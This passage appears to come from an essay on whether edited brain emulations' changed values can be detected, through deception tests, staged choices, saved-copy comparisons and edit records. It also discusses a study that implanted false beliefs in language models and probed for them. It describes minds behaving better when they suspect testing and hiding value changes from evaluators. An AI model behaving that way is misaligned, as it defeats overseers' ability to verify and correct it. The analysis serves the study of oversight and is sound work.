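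Repeating the test would not help, because the 15 would sincerely give the same answer each time. Using the test to choose between edits could make matters worse. If a company tried many edits and dropped any that produced a mind that failed, it would remove the harmful edits that minds notice and try to hide, but keep the ones they don't notice. In the example, three quarters of all the changed minds are unaware of the change, but every changed mind that passes the test is unaware of it.

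Failing to detect changed values would do more harm if the emulation were then copied. Shulman imagines governments staffing an army or a police force with very many copies of one trusted emulation. If officials picked one of the 95 at random and copied it a thousand times, there would be about a 16% chance that all thousand had changed values. The copies would share the same faults, unlike a thousand different people, whose faults an employer can expect to vary.

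### Whether the brain might know better

A mind with a false belief about its values might still contain something that contradicts the belief, although the argument assumes it doesn't. Slotnick and Schacter found traces in early visual cortex of shapes that participants denied having seen, and interpreted them as priming. A sensitive enough test might detect a similar trace of the truth about a person's values.

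Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-deception*, looked for something like this in voice recognition. They proposed that a person is self-deceived only if she holds two contradictory beliefs at the same time, is unaware of one of them, and has a motive for being unaware of it. They then asked 60 undergraduates to identify recordings of their own and other people's voices. When participants named the wrong speaker, there were signs that at some level they had identified the voice correctly, and they did not seem to know that they had made mistakes.

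To test for a motive, Gur and Sackeim first gave another 60 undergraduates an experience of success or failure. Those who had failed more often misidentified their own voices, and those who had succeeded more often misidentified other people's. The researchers took this to mean that people avoid recognising themselves when they feel bad about themselves.

A change in skin conductance served as the sign of correct recognition. Gibbins and Douglas (1985), in *Voice recognition and self-deception*, objected that almost exactly the same mismatch between skin response and spoken answer appears when people listen for a voice that is not their own. Nobody has an obvious motive to avoid recognising a stranger. They also offered other explanations for the effects of success and failure, and argued that the burden of proof remained with Gur and Sackeim.

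A mismatch between a person's spoken answer and her skin response is, alone, weak evidence of self-deception. Suppose that each is right for about 90% of voices and that their errors are independent. Out of 100 voices, she would name about 10 wrongly, and her skin response would be right for about nine of those. A researcher would then find a correct skin response for nearly every spoken mistake, even though she has no hidden belief to keep from herself.

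For detecting sincere errors, however, it doesn't much matter whether the participants deceived themselves. Either way, their skin responses carried information that their spoken answers lacked. Gibbins and Douglas's finding may even help the objection, because it suggests that such mismatches don't require a motive, and the edited woman has no motive to misjudge herself.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but is open to a similar doubt. PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self-deception* describes an experiment in which sweat gland activity was much higher when participants lied than when they answered truthfully. When they were unsure how well they had performed, the activity fell between the two levels. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of unconscious deception. But uncertainty itself could be slightly stressful, and a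 mind that felt certain of its values might not show this response.

It is less clear that an edit would leave such a trace. In the voice experiments, the recording contained the right answer, and the participant's hearing could process it while she was giving the wrong one. A question about the edited woman's values doesn't contain the answer. For there to be a trace, some part of her mind would have to register what she now cares about, independently of her beliefs about herself.

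Whether any part does so would depend on the edit. If the engineers had only suppressed her old concern for others, it might survive underneath, as the original colour seemed to in the candy-box experiment, and conflict with her new behaviour. If they had replaced it completely, she would still have her memories of acting kindly, but nothing would contradict them until she next had the chance to be kind. If they had also altered those memories to fit the new value, there might be no conflict, though how she describes herself might change too.

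By Gur and Sackeim's criteria, a completely edited mind would not be deceiving itself, because it would hold one belief about its values rather than two contradictory ones. A search for the belief it really holds would find the false one.

### Whether better access would remove the limit

Investigators would have far better access to an emulation than to a living brain. They could record every simulated neuron without scanner noise. They could also return it to the same saved state before each question, so earlier questions could not affect its answers, as they might a witness's. If the limits on memory detection are partly technological, many of them should disappear.

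A more precise deception test would still detect only whether a person believes what she says. Even a perfect test would show that the woman's statement matches her belief that other people matter to her. Better data would make the investigator surer of that result, which was already correct, but it would still be a mistake to treat the result as an answer to a different question.

An investigator with complete access to the software might be able to read her values directly, without asking her anything. That would be a test of values rather than a deception test, and it would require knowing which patterns of activity make up a value. On Sandberg and Bostrom's account, people could build a working emulation long before they knew that.

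One way around this would be to train a decoder on many emulations. But if it were trained on their descriptions of themselves, it could learn to read their self-image instead of their values and still look accurate, because in most minds the two presumably agree fairly well. A decoder that separated hits from correct rejections had the same problem, because what people believed about an item matched its history on every trial. The developers would have to train the decoder on what emulations do, then test it on cases where conduct and self-description disagree.

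Language models already allow this kind of complete access, and research on them suggests that it helps only sometimes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on tens of thousands of invented documents that presented a falsehood as fact, such as the claim that cakes are normally baked at 450°F. They used probes, simple decoders trained on ordinary true and false statements, to read from a model's internal activity whether it represented a claim as true. Except for the most absurd falsehoods, the probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. In a harder test on a smaller model, new probes trained on known examples of implanted falsehoods distinguished most such falsehoods from genuine knowledge. But they missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training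 data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues also warn that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief, since the probes may have picked up quirks of the invented documents. The study did not test beliefs about values, so it bears only indirectly on the edited woman. It does suggest that a false belief can pass as true on a general test of belief, and that a test trained on known edits can do better.

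Another limit would remain in humans even with better instruments. *Evidence of memory from brain data* points out that researchers have tried to detect memories of past events but not past states of mind, and that it isn't clear how anyone could. With an emulation, an investigator could start up a copy saved five years ago and study it.

### Checks that do not depend on belief

Shulman suggests that developers could get a clear picture of emulations' loyalties by putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and by observing their software directly. He does not propose relying on what emulations say about themselves. Staged situations are more promising than psychological questionnaires, which would have the same weakness as a deception test because the woman would describe the person she used to be.

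Sandberg and Bostrom say less about checking values. Their standards for a successful emulation of an individual include being more like that person's brain than any other, responding in the right ways, and keeping most of the person's memories and skills. A more demanding standard is passing a personalised Turing test, which means that people who knew the original could not tell whether answers came from the person or the emulation. They don't examine this standard or the philosophical ones, and their chapter on validation covers how accurately the model reproduces the brain.

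The personalised Turing test could easily miss the change in the edited woman. If her friends only exchanged messages with her, she would tell the old stories and express the old opinions, and they might suspect nothing. They would be more likely to notice the change if they could see how she treated them when they needed help.

#### Staged choices

In a staged choice, the investigator gives the emulation a chance to act on the value and watches what it does. For example, the woman might discover while doing her accounts that she has overcharged a stranger who will never find out. Her beliefs about her own kindness don't directly determine whether she pays the money back.

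Suppose an unedited mind does the kind thing in 90% of such situations and a mind with changed values does it in 60%. The investigator tests each mind in 20 situations and passes it if it does the kind thing in at least 16. If the choices are independent, about 96% of the unedited minds pass, but only about 5% of the changed ones. Of the 95 minds that passed the perfect deception test, about 77 would also pass this one, and on average fewer than one of those would have changed values. The risk that a mind that passes has changed values falls from about 16% to about 1%.

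The figures are invented, and the result depends on choosing situations that involve the changed value. If the edit had made the woman cruel to animals but all 20 situations concerned money, she would do as well as anyone. A staged choice also cannot show why she acted. She might repay the stranger because she is honest, because she fears an audit, or because she thinks of herself as kind and behaves accordingly.

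An emulation that suspected a test might also behave better than usual. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that a simulated environment good enough to fool the senses would take only a tiny fraction of the computing power that the emulation needs. They cite evidence that people overlook changes of about 20% in the length of objects when they are not paying attention. The simulated events may be harder to make convincing than the surroundings, because an emulation would know that it is an emulation and that people test emulations.

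This problem is worse for the five minds that know their values have changed, because they have a reason to behave well whenever they suspect that someone is watching. The 15 that don't know aren't hiding the change, so a deception test misses them, but staged choices should work best on them. A deception test should work best on the five, which are also the most likely to see through the staging, so there would be a good case for using both.

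#### Comparison with a saved copy

A copy saved before the edit could supply the 90% figure for an unedited mind. An investigator could run the earlier and later copies through the same situations and compare their choices. Researchers studying dementia had to rely on relatives' memories of what the patient used to be like, but a saved copy would let the investigator observe the earlier person directly.

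One different choice would prove little. Sandberg and Bostrom note that emulations may diverge from each other or from the original because of noise or chaos, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. Even a system of three neurons can be chaotic. The investigator would need to run each copy many times and check whether the later copy's choices fall outside the earlier copy's normal range.

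Small changes that build up would be especially hard to catch. Suppose 30 edits each lower the chance that the woman does the kind thing by one percentage point, taking it from 90% to 60% in total. The investigator would need about 7,500 runs of each copy to make the first drop twice as large as its standard error. If developers compared each version only with the one before it, they could accept all 30 edits without noticing a change. If they compared the final version with the original, the total drop would be twice its standard error after about 15 runs of each copy. Developers who alter emulations gradually, as Shulman expects, would therefore need to keep the original and continue comparing new versions with it.

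The woman's choices could change without her values changing. If an edit made her better at reading faces, she might comfort more people because she noticed more distress. If it made her faster, she might finish her work sooner and have time to help. Comparing her with the earlier copy would show that her conduct had changed, but not why. It would also treat the earlier copy as the standard, even though the original's values may not have been good and she may not have described them correctly.

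#### Records of the edit

With a complete record, the investigator could see which parts of the software the engineers had changed, and when. Like the study list in a word-list experiment, the record would establish what happened without relying on anyone's memory. If the edited woman said that nobody had altered her, the investigator could use the record to prove her wrong.

A record of edits to a mind would be only weak evidence about its values. Without knowing what the altered parts do, an investigator could not tell a change in speed from a change in concern for others. Shulman also recognises that copies might come to value different things because they have different experiences, and the record would not show this. Someone hiding an edit could also falsify the record.

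The deception test could be useful if the investigator had both the record and good evidence that the woman's values had changed. Langleben and colleagues remark that if the polygraph were reliable, a person who passed it while making a claim known to be false could be diagnosed with a delusion. By the same reasoning, if staged choices showed that the woman no longer cared about other people's feelings, and she passed a reliable deception test while saying that she did, the investigator could conclude that she didn't know she had stopped caring. The investigator could then show her the record and her choices and ask again. She might sincerely change her answer, or keep it because she found the evidence unconvincing. But if she became convinced and still gave the old answer, she would be lying, and the test could detect the lie.

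Nobody knows yet how often each of these checks would be wrong. To measure how well software can reconstruct a network of neurons from brain scans, Sandberg and Bostrom propose giving it artificial data in which the true network is already known. Developers could test checks on values similarly, by deliberately changing a value in some copies and seeing how often each check detected the change. This would show how well the checks detect changes that engineers know how to make, but an accidental change might affect the mind in ways that nobody had thought to include in the test.
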